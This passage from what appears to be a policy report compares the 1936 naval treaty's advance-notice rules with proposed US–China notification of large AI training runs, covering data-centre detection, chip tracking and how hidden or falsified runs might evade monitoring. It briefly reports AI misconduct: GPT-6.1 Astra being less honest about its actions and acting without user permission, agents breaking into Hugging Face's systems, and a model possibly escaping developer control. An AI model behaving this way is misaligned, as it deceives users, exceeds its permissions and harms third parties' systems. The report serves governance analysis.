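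Even an honest result can be hard for a foreign government to interpret. The 2025 review describes the researcher Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test of a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. A model may answer biology questions very well but be unable to help a beginner make a weapon. Scores can also change considerably with the wording of the questions. Righetti would prefer tests whose results would persuade officials directly, such as a controlled trial of whether non-experts could make a biological weapon with a model's help. If Washington and Beijing used such a test to warn each other, it would have to persuade officials in both capitals.

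Most of these plans use a bad result as a reason to stop work. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023 that AI developers coordinate pauses based on tests for dangerous capabilities. The MIRI draft lets the technical body halt a run, and the 2025 treaty proposal requires governments to do so. Governments could also use capability notices simply to warn each other. If a government announced that a company would soon release a model unusually good at finding software flaws, other countries could repair their systems before the release. The second stage in MIRI's appendix comes closest to this because it includes notice of major releases as well as runs, but it does not explicitly require release notices to describe what the model can do.

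### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September 2026, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). The proposal left out US chip export controls, and China did not immediately say whether it accepted.

Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to the system at the White House later that week. The White House also said that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). It said the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

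Bessent gave more detail on the plans in a speech prepared for 10 November, which The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) summarised. The dialogue was meant to reduce shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two countries to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and keeping humans in command of the technology. They had also agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents.

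A week later, much of the channel's design was still unknown. Bessent had said either country should be able to send a prompt warning about a serious incident involving its own models. But public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The 1936 naval treaty, by contrast, specified which diplomats could receive a notice.

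The channel would also cover different events. If an American company's model broke into Chinese computers, Washington would presumably send an alert. If the same company planned to start training a model ten times larger the next month, nothing Bessent described would require Washington to mention it. An alert might reveal a run by accident, for example if a model escaped its developer's control during training, but by then the run would be under way.

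The exchange on testing is closer to a capability notice, although Bessent spoke of sharing testing practices and did not mention results. Each country could learn how the other tests its models without learning how the models performed. Common methods could still be useful later, as the navies' shared definition of displacement was, because American and Chinese officials would need them to understand each other's results.

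Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, where Asia-Pacific leaders gathered on 18 and 19 November. Press accounts do not make clear whether officials held the first session of the dialogue there. The most specific result on AI was an understanding that humans must always be involved in military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Bessent announced it in a television interview and that it did not appear in any written statement from the talks. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) relays an account from the Chinese news agency Xinhua, in which Xi called for the two countries to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control. Such an understanding concerns how armed forces use AI, and either country could keep it without disclosing what it was training.

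Trump told NBC that he and Xi had both favoured at least minimal safeguards, but when asked what these would involve, he said they had not gone into definitions. The Romanian news report *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi* covers the interview and describes a joint declaration that Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin adopted at the summit. The declaration's listed subjects are strategic stability, international security, supplies of oil products and reform of the United Nations, and do not include AI.

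Trump also opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology at the summit, VOA reported. That position rules out something like the MIRI draft, but it fits more easily with a simple exchange of notices, which would leave both countries free to train what they liked. Washington has licensed some chip sales to China, including Nvidia's H200, but Bessent said after the summit that it would keep restricting the most advanced chips. Access to those chips is Belfield's main inducement for joining a reporting system, and for now Washington is not offering it to China. The two presidents were expected to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

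## Can outsiders see a training run as they could see a hull?

The naval powers had other sources of information besides notices. They kept attachés in foreign capitals and read each other's budgets. A battleship took years to build in one of a few large shipyards, so a government could hardly keep one secret, though it could hide the ship's tonnage and guns. Outsiders can likewise find many of the largest AI data centres and estimate their size, but they usually cannot tell whether the chips inside are training a model, which a notice would have to report.

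### What foreigners knew about Japanese and Italian ships

In December 1936, eleven months before Japan laid the keel of the Yamato, naval attachés in Tokyo thought Japan might build one or more battleships as large as 50,000 tons, with guns of 16 inches or more. Grew explained to Washington the theory that such ships might make existing battleships obsolete and so give Japan a fleet equal in quality, if not in numbers. Analysts of the Japanese budget calculated that about 130 million yen would go to the new building programme in the next financial year. The British ambassador told Grew in confidence that Japan was testing 18-inch guns as well as 16-inch ones, probably on monitors, small ships built to carry very heavy guns. The American attaché had no direct information about these tests.

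These guesses came closer to the Yamato, with its 18.1-inch guns, than the reports of early 1938 did. According to Weapons and Warfare's *Yamato 1941 Part I* (2020), the US Navy knew by 1942 that Japan had built at least two ships of this class, but its intelligence office assumed that they displaced 45,000 tons and had 16-inch guns. Britain had picked up a clue to the right calibre before work on the ship began, but an isolated report of that kind is easy to discount, and the Americans were still assuming the wrong calibre more than five years later.

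The Americans improved their estimate only after photographing one of the ships at Truk, a Japanese base in the Pacific, in February 1944. Ship designers studied the picture and concluded that the class must displace at least 60,000 tons, according to a history of wartime intelligence quoted on NavWeaps, a reference site on naval weapons. Weapons and Warfare says that the Americans did not learn the actual displacement until after the war. Both accounts may be right, since the designers had estimated only a minimum.

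Japan tried hard to prevent anyone from taking such a picture earlier. The Nagasaki yard that built the Yamato's sister ship, the Musashi, hung a curtain of hemp rope weighing about 400 tonnes around the hull. On launch day in 1940, the authorities held a citywide air-raid drill to keep people indoors. The hull still sent a wave more than a metre high across the harbour, flooding houses and capsizing fishing boats. The yard had also strengthened its slipway, enlarged its workshops and acquired two floating cranes. A foreigner in Nagasaki could presumably have guessed that the yard was building something very large, but not what guns it would carry.

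Britain had a much better opportunity to examine the Italian heavy cruiser Gorizia. In August 1936 an explosion of aviation fuel damaged her near Tangier, and she went to Gibraltar for repairs. British officials examined her in dry dock and concluded that she exceeded the treaty limit of 10,000 tons. Her standard displacement was about 11,700 tons, though it is unclear how close the British came to that figure. In dry dock they could measure the whole hull, including the part below the waterline, where Germany's false figures for the Bismarck were hardest to check.

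An accident had let Britain carry out an inspection that no treaty provided for. Britain made no formal complaint, so a government's public statements about a rival's ships may be a poor guide to what it knows.

### Finding and measuring a data centre

Epoch AI produces some of the most detailed public estimates of AI data centres by combining news reports, satellite images, permits and company statements. According to its *Methodology*, staff distinguish these sites from warehouses and factories by the combination of outdoor cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and a nearby electrical substation.

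The cooling equipment also helps them estimate the site's size, because almost all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. They identify the type of cooling unit, count the units and their fans, and estimate each unit's capacity from the specifications of hundreds of products. They then correct for heat from lighting and power supplies to estimate the site's IT power, the electrical capacity its computers need. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, they counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW). The cooling-water flow listed in a permit document implied almost exactly the same capacity. Naval architects could check a declared displacement in a similar way.

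Most sites are harder to measure. Epoch AI estimates that about 80 per cent of its figures fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, it settled on 147 MW of total power per building, after six sources gave values between 139 and 190 MW. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, its staff at first mistook one type of cooling for another and got 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, yet a single building can hold tens of thousands of AI chips.

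In September 2026, Epoch AI ranked SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee as the largest AI data center in operation, at about 946 MW. By November, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranked the New Carlisle site in Indiana, which Amazon built for Anthropic, above it. The table also includes a Chinese site for comparison.

| Site | Estimated IT power, November 2026 (MW) | Range within a factor of 1.4 (MW) | Planned IT power (MW) |
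|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, United States | 1,037 | 741 to 1,452 | 1,925 in 2028 |
| Colossus 2, United States | 946 | 676 to 1,324 | 1,531 in 2027 |
| Huawei Horinger, China | 170 | 121 to 238 | 351 in 2028 |

The difference between the two American sites is much smaller than the likely error, so Epoch may have them in the wrong order. An error of this size would also make notices harder to check. The Bismarck's real displacement was 1.19 times the figure Germany gave Britain. If a government understated a data centre's power by the same proportion, an outsider using Epoch's method could not reliably detect it, but would probably notice if the real figure were three times the declared one.

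### What satellites show in China

The Chinese site, at Hohhot in Inner Mongolia, is a good test of what outsiders can learn about a country that publishes less. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), workers began clearing the land in October 2023 and the first building was operating by June 2025. Analysts judged that it was running because its cooling tower fans left coloured streaks in the images, a sign that they were turning. In March 2026 they saw water vapour above the towers. For another building, they also considered the cars parked outside.

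Epoch AI used the site's power and the chips it thought Huawei had installed to estimate a computing capacity equal to 81,000 H100s. The number of chips is less certain than the power, because it depends on which model Huawei used and how full the racks are. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* records that on 6 November the estimates were lowered from 184 to 170 MW and from 89,000 to 81,000 H100-equivalents. By either estimate, the site is far smaller than the leading American ones, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts its computing capacity at 7 per cent of that of Colossus 2.

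Huawei was not hiding the site. The land clearing followed an official ceremony, and a local government later announced that one of the buildings had passed a stage in its completion paperwork. A secret military data centre would have no such ceremony or announcement. Epoch's database grew from 13 large American sites to 86 sites by September 2026, but most are still in the United States. In November Epoch estimated that the database included 45 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 30 to 78 per cent, so its staff cannot say precisely how much they are missing.

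This kind of observation also favours China over the United States. For American sites, Epoch can often find air-quality permits, read Elon Musk's posts and sometimes use drone images. Its sources for Colossus 2 include a power company's update and the document SpaceX filed before selling shares, the modern equivalents of the naval budget that foreign attachés studied in Tokyo. China can read all of this. The United States has fewer such documents about Chinese sites and would have trouble flying drones over them. Washington would therefore probably learn more than Beijing from an exchange limited to data centres. Chinese officials could object, as Japanese naval officers did in 1938, that the weaker side needs its secrecy more.

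Satellites can at least give early warning of new buildings. At Horinger, about twenty months passed between land clearing and the day the first building began operating. But while a shipyard had to lay a new keel for each battleship, the owner of a finished data centre can start one training run after another without any construction that a satellite could photograph.

### Power and chips

Outsiders might detect a large AI site by its electricity use, even without photographs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) puts the demand of 100,000 H100s at about 130 MW and suggests that surveillance of power grids could reveal such sites. It also notes that chip performance per watt increases by a factor of about 1.6 each year. At that rate, a site with the same power supply could do about four times as much computing after three years.

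Power demand is better evidence that a site is large than that it is used for AI. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites an earlier estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide drew more than 10 MW. That estimate probably missed many in China. Smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw large amounts of power around the clock. A utility could identify these customers from its own records, but a foreign government would normally need the utility's help.

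Chips are scarcer than electricity, and few companies can make them. TSMC produces almost all the advanced processors. Three companies make the special memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten think this concentration would make it feasible to track every new AI chip, as Belfield proposed, if governments agreed to.

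Existing chips are harder to account for. Koopmanschap and Barten say that researchers had traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips in Epoch's data to the companies that owned them. Another 1.12 million had unnamed Chinese owners, and about 3.4 million belonged to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave about a million unaccounted for.

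Knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is. When Koopmanschap and Barten wrote, Epoch had identified the sites of only 15 per cent of the chips. The figure Epoch gave in November was much higher, at 45 per cent, partly because it had added sites and perhaps partly because it was measuring computing capacity rather than the number of chips. On either figure, most of the world's AI hardware could be somewhere that Epoch has not looked.

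### How large a hidden site could be

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders could find most sites with the capacity of 10,000 H100s or more, provided that nobody is trying to hide them. Below that size, data centres look increasingly like ordinary commercial buildings. They cannot rule out that a government that tried seriously could hide sites of between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the upper end would be difficult. They do not attach probabilities to these judgements. The million missing chips give a rough but very generous maximum for any hidden site, since a million H100s would need more power than any site Epoch tracks.

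The figure of 10,000 is based on one public study, in which a program classified satellite images. The program recognised every data centre above 10 MW, roughly what 10,000 H100s need, and missed the four smaller ones in its sample. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that this proves only that the larger data centres can be detected. A more determined search might find smaller sites, and intelligence agencies may have better methods than they disclose. How much a determined government could hide is even less certain.

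A hidden site with 10,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of their top speed could perform 1e26 operations, the reporting threshold in the American order of 2023, in about nine and a half months. With 100,000 chips, it would take about a month. A government could therefore conduct a run that once counted as exceptional at a site that outsiders weren't sure existed.

A secret project limited to 100,000 H100-equivalents probably could not keep up with the leaders. A site of that size was the world's largest in September 2024, when SpaceX's first Colossus reached it. Since then, by Epoch's count, the record has doubled about every seven months, and Colossus 2 now has more than a million H100-equivalents. The secret project would need much more efficient training methods to match a model trained openly at the largest sites. If such methods become common, smaller hidden sites will matter, and they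 will be harder to find.

A government could also try to spread one run over many small sites. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) summarises a study of this, based on published experiments and a simulation that extrapolates from them to larger runs. The study found that the MIRI draft already banned such runs but dealt with the risk inadequately. MIRI has since extended the draft's definition of the hardware that governments must register. MIRI says a secret run would then cost nearly twice as much and need five times as many sites.

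With that change, MIRI considers it "highly unlikely" that anyone could keep such a run secret. Governments would already have found most of the chips, and inspectors could visit suspicious sites. The operation would need tens of thousands of locations, and the technicians who visited them would be legally protected if they reported it.

The Yamato is some evidence against relying too much on whistleblowers. A battleship also needed a large workforce, yet Japan kept the ship's gun calibre from the US Navy for years after laying the keel. Information leaked, if the British report of 1936 was accurate, but the people who later needed it were not persuaded. A technician who revealed a secret AI site might also fail to persuade people unless inspectors could visit it.

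Much of the disagreement between optimists and sceptics comes from assuming different rules. MIRI describes a treaty with a chip register, inspections and protection for informants. Governments that only exchanged notices would have none of these and would depend on satellites, their own spies and public documents. Koopmanschap and Barten found that eight existing proposals for AI agreements paid more attention to monitoring declared chips than to finding hidden ones. They think the search for hidden sites is the part most likely to fail as smaller sites become capable of dangerous training.

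Daley is more optimistic that outsiders can see the largest runs. He calls such a run a "reasonably visible industrial event" because it needs so many chips, so much power and so much coordination that it can leave evidence before the model is finished. This is persuasive for the hardware at a site like Colossus 2, but less persuasive for the run itself, since the site also uses chips and power for other work.

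### What the chips are doing

Spinning fans and water vapour show outsiders that a data centre is operating, but not whether it is training a model or answering users' questions, since both keep chips busy and produce heat. Epoch AI points out that the buildings at a site might not share a network. One company may be training a model in one building while another company serves customers next door.

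Outsiders may not know whose work a data center is running. SpaceX's AI business owns the first Colossus, but Anthropic uses it. Anthropic was also due to start using Colossus 2 in June 2026, and SpaceX had a partnership with the coding company Cursor to use Colossus machines. For many other sites, the rental agreements are secret. If China saw that Colossus 2 was operating at full power, it could not tell from that alone whether the chips were training an Anthropic model, a SpaceX model or no model at all.

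Military use is equally hard to recognise. A battleship had heavy guns and armour that no merchant ship needed. Daley observes that one cluster of chips may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. Its owner could switch between these uses from one day to the next without altering the building.

To detect a training run, a monitor would need to know how the chips are connected, how heavily they are being used, what data passes between them and something about the computation itself. This information could also reveal how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power and which sites support national security work, so governments would be reluctant to share it. The naval powers had less to lose from inspections of finished hulls, but they never agreed to them.

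Satellite images of the Horinger site may not show how large a training run is, or whether there is one. If Huawei used all 81,000 H100-equivalents for one run, at 40 per cent of top speed for three months, the run would total about 2.5e26 FLOP. A run on a quarter of the chips for one month would total about 2e25, less than a tenth as much. If Huawei used the whole site to answer customers' questions, there would be no training run. An error of 40 per cent in the estimate of the site's power matters little compared with the differences between these cases.

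### Working backwards from finished models

Outsiders can sometimes estimate a run's size after the developer releases the model. Training the most common kind of language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. OpenAI disclosed in 2020 that GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. Six times the product of these figures is 3.15e23 operations (FLOP), almost exactly the total OpenAI published. But when OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size, hardware and training compute, citing competition and safety.

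Recent estimates of training compute are most reliable for models whose developers have published the parameters. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by MIRI researchers, estimates about 4e24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1 and about 5e24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, both of which anyone can download. According to the paper, only some models have confident estimates because public data is lacking.

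Their chart uses data from 2025, so it doesn't show whether anyone outside has a reliable figure for a closed frontier model released in 2026. To produce one without the developer's help, an outsider would have to know which chips the company used, for how long and how efficiently, and what share of them it devoted to that model. The developer may also have used several sites, or done later training elsewhere. An outsider could set an upper limit from the hardware available to the company, but the true figure could easily be ten times lower.

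A ship's size follows closely enough from its visible shape that the American designers who studied one obscured photograph from Truk could estimate a minimum within a few thousand tons of the true figure. The size of a training run is harder to estimate. Outsiders can test a finished model's abilities, but they cannot reliably infer from them how many operations were used to train it, because training methods keep improving.

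## Can a training run be described in advance as a warship was?

Outsiders can seldom tell what a data centre's chips are doing, so a rival would rely on the notice for most of what it knew about a coming training run. A developer could fill in much of the notice, because before a large run starts it knows how many chips it will use, where they are and roughly how long the work should take, though not what the finished model will be able to do. The 1936 rules were also written for ships that took years to build, whereas a very large run can finish in a month.

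### The 1936 rules rewritten for AI

The table adapts the main notice rules of the *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* to training runs, in illustrative wording. It uses 1e26 FLOP, the reporting threshold in the 2023 US executive order, and keeps the treaty's 120-day waiting period.

| Rule for warships in 1936 | The same rule for training runs |
|---|---|
| By 30 April, the number of ships planned in each category and the largest gun of each | By 30 April, the number of runs above 1e26 FLOP that developers plan to start that year, and the size of each |
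| Fifteen particulars of each ship, four months before laying the keel | Particulars of each run, 120 days before it starts |
| No keel until 120 days after both documents arrive | No start until 120 days after both documents arrive |
| An important change before the keel restarts the wait | An important change before the start restarts the wait |
| For a ship ordered by an outside country: contract date promptly, particulars as soon as possible, no wait | For a run hosted for a developer from an outside country: the same |
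| Particulars again within a month after completion | Actual figures within a month after the run ends |

The naval programme listed the calibre of each ship's largest gun. The closest equivalent in AI is a model's capability, which nobody knows a year ahead, so the rewritten programme lists the planned size instead.

Even the number of runs in a year would be hard to state in advance. In the summer and autumn of 2026 OpenAI twice paused advanced training for safety reasons and held back one very large run, and it could not have foreseen any of this in April. The treaty let a government drop a ship from its programme but not add one until the next year. Under the same rule for AI, a careful government would list every run its companies might want. Governments had less reason to pad their naval programmes, because they normally had to ask their legislatures for the money. An AI programme renewed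 every quarter, like the one the Commerce Department proposed in 2024, would need less padding.

The rule for foreign customers has a different weakness. A shipyard had the drawings of the ship it was building, but a cloud company may know only how many chips a customer has rented and for how long. It may not know the model's size, or even that the customer is training one. The host government could report the hardware and the dates, but it would depend on the customer for everything else, and the customer's government would not be bound by the treaty. If the customer came from a treaty country, that country would report the run, since the 1936 rules covered ships a government ordered abroad as well as at home.

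### A specimen notice

Suppose a company called Example AI wants to start a training run on 1 September 2027, and its government sends the following notice 120 days earlier, on 4 May. All the figures are illustrative.

| Particular in 1936 | Entry for the training run | Could the developer give it truthfully before starting? |
|---|---|---|
| Name or designation | Example AI, run 2027-03 | Yes |
| Category | Pre-training of a new general-purpose language model | Yes |
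| Standard displacement | 5e26 FLOP | Yes, as a plan |
| Length, beam and draught | 2 trillion parameters; 42 trillion tokens of training data | Yes, but these are trade secrets |
| Horsepower, speed and machinery | 100,000 chips at one named site, each able to perform 1e15 operations a second, at 40 per cent effective use | Yes, though effective use is an estimate |
| Type of fuel | Text and computer code, some of it written by an earlier model | Yes, in broad terms |
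| Provision for aircraft | Up to 1e26 FLOP of later training; access to a web browser and programming tools | Roughly |
| Whether designed to lay mines | No training aimed at cyberattack | Yes for the aim, no for the result |
| Guns and torpedo tubes | Capabilities unknown; test results to follow | No |
| Date of laying the keel (sent separately in 1936) | Start on 1 September 2027, end about 24 January 2028 | Yes for the start; the end may move |

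Some of these pairings are loose, but most of the notice is information a company would need for its own planning. A recipient could also check the total in two ways. Multiplying the number of parameters by the number of tokens, and then by six, gives 5.04e26 operations. The declared chips, at the declared speed and effective use, would perform 5.01e26 operations in 145 days. A government that wanted to understate the total would have to alter other entries to match, as the German navy altered the Bismarck's draught.

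Effective use, the share of the chips' top speed used for training, would be the easiest entry to falsify. Satellite images can help an analyst estimate the number of chips but not this share. If Example AI really achieved 50 per cent, the same site would perform about 6.3e26 operations in the same time, a quarter more than the notice declared.

Accurate entries would also reveal sensitive information. Daley warns that a series of routine compliance reports could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, especially to a rival that combined them with data on electricity use, hiring and publications. A treaty could omit the most sensitive entries, the parameters and the data, but recipients would then lose one of their two checks on the total.

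### A wait longer than the work

The specimen's 100,000 chips perform 4e19 useful operations a second. At that rate, a run of 1e26 FLOP takes about 29 days, and a run of 5e26, roughly the highest public estimate for any run in 2025, takes about 145 days. A 120-day wait would be four times as long as the smaller run and nearly as long as the larger one. A million such chips would finish the smaller run in about three days and the larger one in about two weeks. Actual run times depend on the chips, the network and the number of breakdowns, so these figures only illustrate the scale.

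The Yamato took a little over four years to build, from keel-laying to completion. If Japan had accepted the four-month wait, that would have added about 8 per cent to the building time. A proportional wait for a 29-day training run would be just over two days.

A naval rival got most of its warning while the ship was under construction, when it still had years to respond. In AI, nearly all the warning would have to come from the wait. That makes the wait more valuable to the recipient and more burdensome for the developer. The company could use its chips to serve customers or carry out smaller runs in the meantime, but the design of the planned run would age. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, they improve by a factor of about 1.4 in 120 days.

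The rule on changes would make this worse. Suppose Example AI found a better method on 31 August and its government reported it the same day. The company could not start until 29 December. It would do better to start on 1 September with the old design and switch the next day, because the naval rule stopped applying once the keel was down. Shipbuilders had the same incentive, but they could not easily replace a battleship's armour halfway through construction, whereas a developer can change the data or the training method mid-run. A workable rule for AI would probably have to cover only changes in size, for example by requiring a new notice if the planned total rose by a quarter. It would also have to apply after the run had started.

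Under the treaty, a government that lost a ship by accident could replace it without the four-month wait. A developer could have the same right to restart a failed run, although a failed run would be much easier to fake than the loss of a ship.

A shorter wait might suit AI better. The Helsinki agreement of 1975 required 21 days' notice of large military manoeuvres, which, like training runs, use existing equipment and last for days or weeks. Three weeks would give a rival time to ask questions and alert the people who defend its computer networks, but not to build a data centre.

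### What counts as one run

Unlike a warship, which had one keel and one completion date, a model often has several periods of training, and a company may turn one pre-trained model into a series of products. After pre-training, developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely.

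OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra shows how reusing a base model can make training runs hard to count. OpenAI decided in September 2026 not to release the model. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the company hoped to create later versions of GPT-6 by putting the same base model through further reinforcement learning. Under a rule that treated pre-training as the equivalent of laying a keel, those later versions would need no notice. OpenAI also says in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that advances in reasoning let it improve models "sometimes without major new training runs".

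A notice limited to pre-training would have missed a great deal. In November 2026 OpenAI published figures showing that the pre-trained models behind GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, predicted text about equally well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. He adds that pre-training began to improve again with GPT-5.3.

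Counting each run separately would also be easy to exploit. A company could pre-train a model with 6e25 FLOP and then do three reinforcement-learning runs of 2e25 each. The total is 1.2e26, but no single run reaches the threshold. If the rule added up all the compute that went into the model, the company would have to give notice before the third reinforcement-learning run. Every small update after that would also need a notice, so the rule would need a minimum step, such as a 20 per cent increase since the last notice. The same rule could cover a model that its developer updates every week and that therefore never has a new starting date.

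The total should probably include the computation that generates the model's attempts in reinforcement learning. An engineer might call this inference, because the model is answering questions rather than changing its parameters, but training cannot proceed without it. If a treaty left it out, a developer could report only a fraction of a large run.

Distillation is harder to count because it trains a small model to imitate the outputs of a larger one. A run of 1e24 FLOP might produce a model that gets much of its ability from another run of 5e26. Adding the larger model's total to each of ten small ones would make one enormous run look like ten. Naming the larger model in the notice would be simpler, and developers may soon have the records to do this. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, guidelines OpenAI published in September 2026 recommend that its training systems make it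 easy to trace every later use of a misaligned model, such as generating data or grading other models.

An AI version of the 1936 rule on converting ships could apply when a company planned to turn a general model into one that specialised in finding software flaws. But if ordinary training produced the same ability and the company only discovered it afterwards, it would have had no plan to announce.

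None of these definitions would cover gains from extra computation when a model is used. A reasoning model works through a problem in writing before it answers, and it can often solve harder problems with more time. Daley points out that this can add new capabilities without another training run. Two countries could therefore declare identical training runs and get very different results because one had many more chips for using its model.

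### What a count of operations leaves out

The naval powers carefully defined their unit, standard displacement. It included the crew, their drinking water, and all the ammunition and stores a ship would carry in war, but not its fuel. Designers could therefore give a ship bigger fuel tanks so that it could sail much farther. The extra fuel made the ship heavier at sea but did not count toward its 35,000-ton limit.

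Negotiators on AI would face similar choices. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that its new safety monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much compute as the inference being monitored. If a treaty counted monitoring towards the size of a run, a developer could get under the threshold by monitoring less. If it left monitoring out, developers would have a reason to label other work as monitoring. The treaty would also have to specify the number format, because an H100 can perform about twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, though the 8-bit operations are less precise. The naval treaty avoided this kind of confusion by defining the ton.

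The connection between operations and what the model can do is the looser part of the measure. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given performance in language models had halved about every eight months, with a range of five to 14 months. Their data ended in 2023, so the estimate may understate recent progress. The next table applies that range, the older estimate for image recognition and a tripling of efficiency each year to a model that takes 1e26 FLOP to train today.

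| Assumption | Gain per year | FLOP needed two years later | Days on 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, slow end of the range | 1.8 times | 3.0e25 | 9 |
| Image recognition, 2012 to 2021 | 2.5 times | 1.6e25 | 5 |
| Language models, central estimate | 2.8 times | 1.3e25 | 4 |
| Illustrative tripling | 3 times | 1.1e25 | 3 |
| Language models, fast end of the range | 5.3 times | 3.6e24 | 1 |

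On every assumption, a model that needed a notice today could be trained again two years later without one, unless governments lowered the threshold. The 1936 treaty was due to last until the end of 1942. If efficiency tripled every year for five years, a model that took 1e26 FLOP to train would take only about 4e23. Governments could write a yearly reduction in the threshold into an AI treaty, but they would have to agree on the rate. Daley expects opponents of an agreement to use such questions against it, presenting each technical uncertainty as proof that it cannot work.

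The measure works better for comparing runs that start at about the same time. Companies tend to use efficiency gains to train more capable models rather than to reproduce old ones more cheaply, so the largest declared runs in any year would still show roughly who was trying to advance the frontier. The comparison would be less reliable if one country had much better methods than the other.

OpenAI has suggested a different unit. Its chief scientist argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen before. OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, and lower is better. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a recent model that began solving long-standing mathematical problems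 about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-4's uncertainty about the next token was equivalent to a choice among about 2.5 equally likely options, and the recent model's to a choice among about 2.1.

Perplexity reflects improvements in training methods, which a count of operations misses. Mowshowitz quotes an employee of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, who thought perplexity much better than compute alone for this reason, but was unsure that it was exactly the right measure. Developers can also forecast perplexity. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's score on a similar measure from much smaller runs. The specimen notice could therefore include an expected perplexity.

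A rival would have trouble using the figure. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) notes that OpenAI's scores come from its own internal computer code, which other developers cannot test their models on. Developers also use different training data and divide text into tokens differently, so their scores are not directly comparable. Letting a model reason in writing makes it more capable without changing its perplexity, so perplexity misses this gain, as does a count of training operations.

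### Why a capability notice comes late

Naval architects chose a ship's guns and designed it to reach a certain speed. Because the finished ship might fall short of its design, the treaty required notice of the "designed speed" before construction and of the ship's particulars again at completion. But builders always knew what guns a ship was meant to carry before they laid its keel.

AI developers know much less in advance. OpenAI listed the abilities that had appeared as its models' perplexity scores fell, but Pachocki stressed that it had not been obvious beforehand that they would appear at those levels. He expects more important capabilities when models reach scores between 0.68 and 0.7. According to The Free Press Journal, he said OpenAI does not know what these will be and may not be testing for them. Even if OpenAI wanted to cooperate, it could not honestly give a government a list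 of capabilities before such a run.

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that, after internal tests, it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in GPT-6 Astra. Under the company's rules, a model can reach that level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September, 25 days later. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model scored perfectly on a test of exploiting known flaws. Because its training data might have included those flaws, the company then built another test from 20 more recently disclosed vulnerabilities. Experts also tested Astra against a protected browser and operating system, where it found new flaws and combined them into working attacks.

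Those tests needed a trained model, so even a prompt capability notice could not have reached another government before training, though it could have arrived before release. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official as saying that OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration it planned to delay the model. That was an informal notice to the company's own government about a release date.

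Testing can also reveal that a model has become worse. GPT-6.1 Astra was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission. A notice of what the company intended to build would not have included either change.

### Runs that OpenAI has announced

Developers plan large runs in advance, even when they are uncertain what the resulting model will be able to do. A company has to reserve chips, prepare data and assign staff, and it may discuss the run publicly before starting it. On 18 August 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its "largest planned frontier RL [reinforcement learning] run remains on hold" while it did smaller-scale training and checked its safeguards. This followed a July incident in which OpenAI agents taking a cyber test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 1 September OpenAI reported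 that it had restarted the large run on 28 August.

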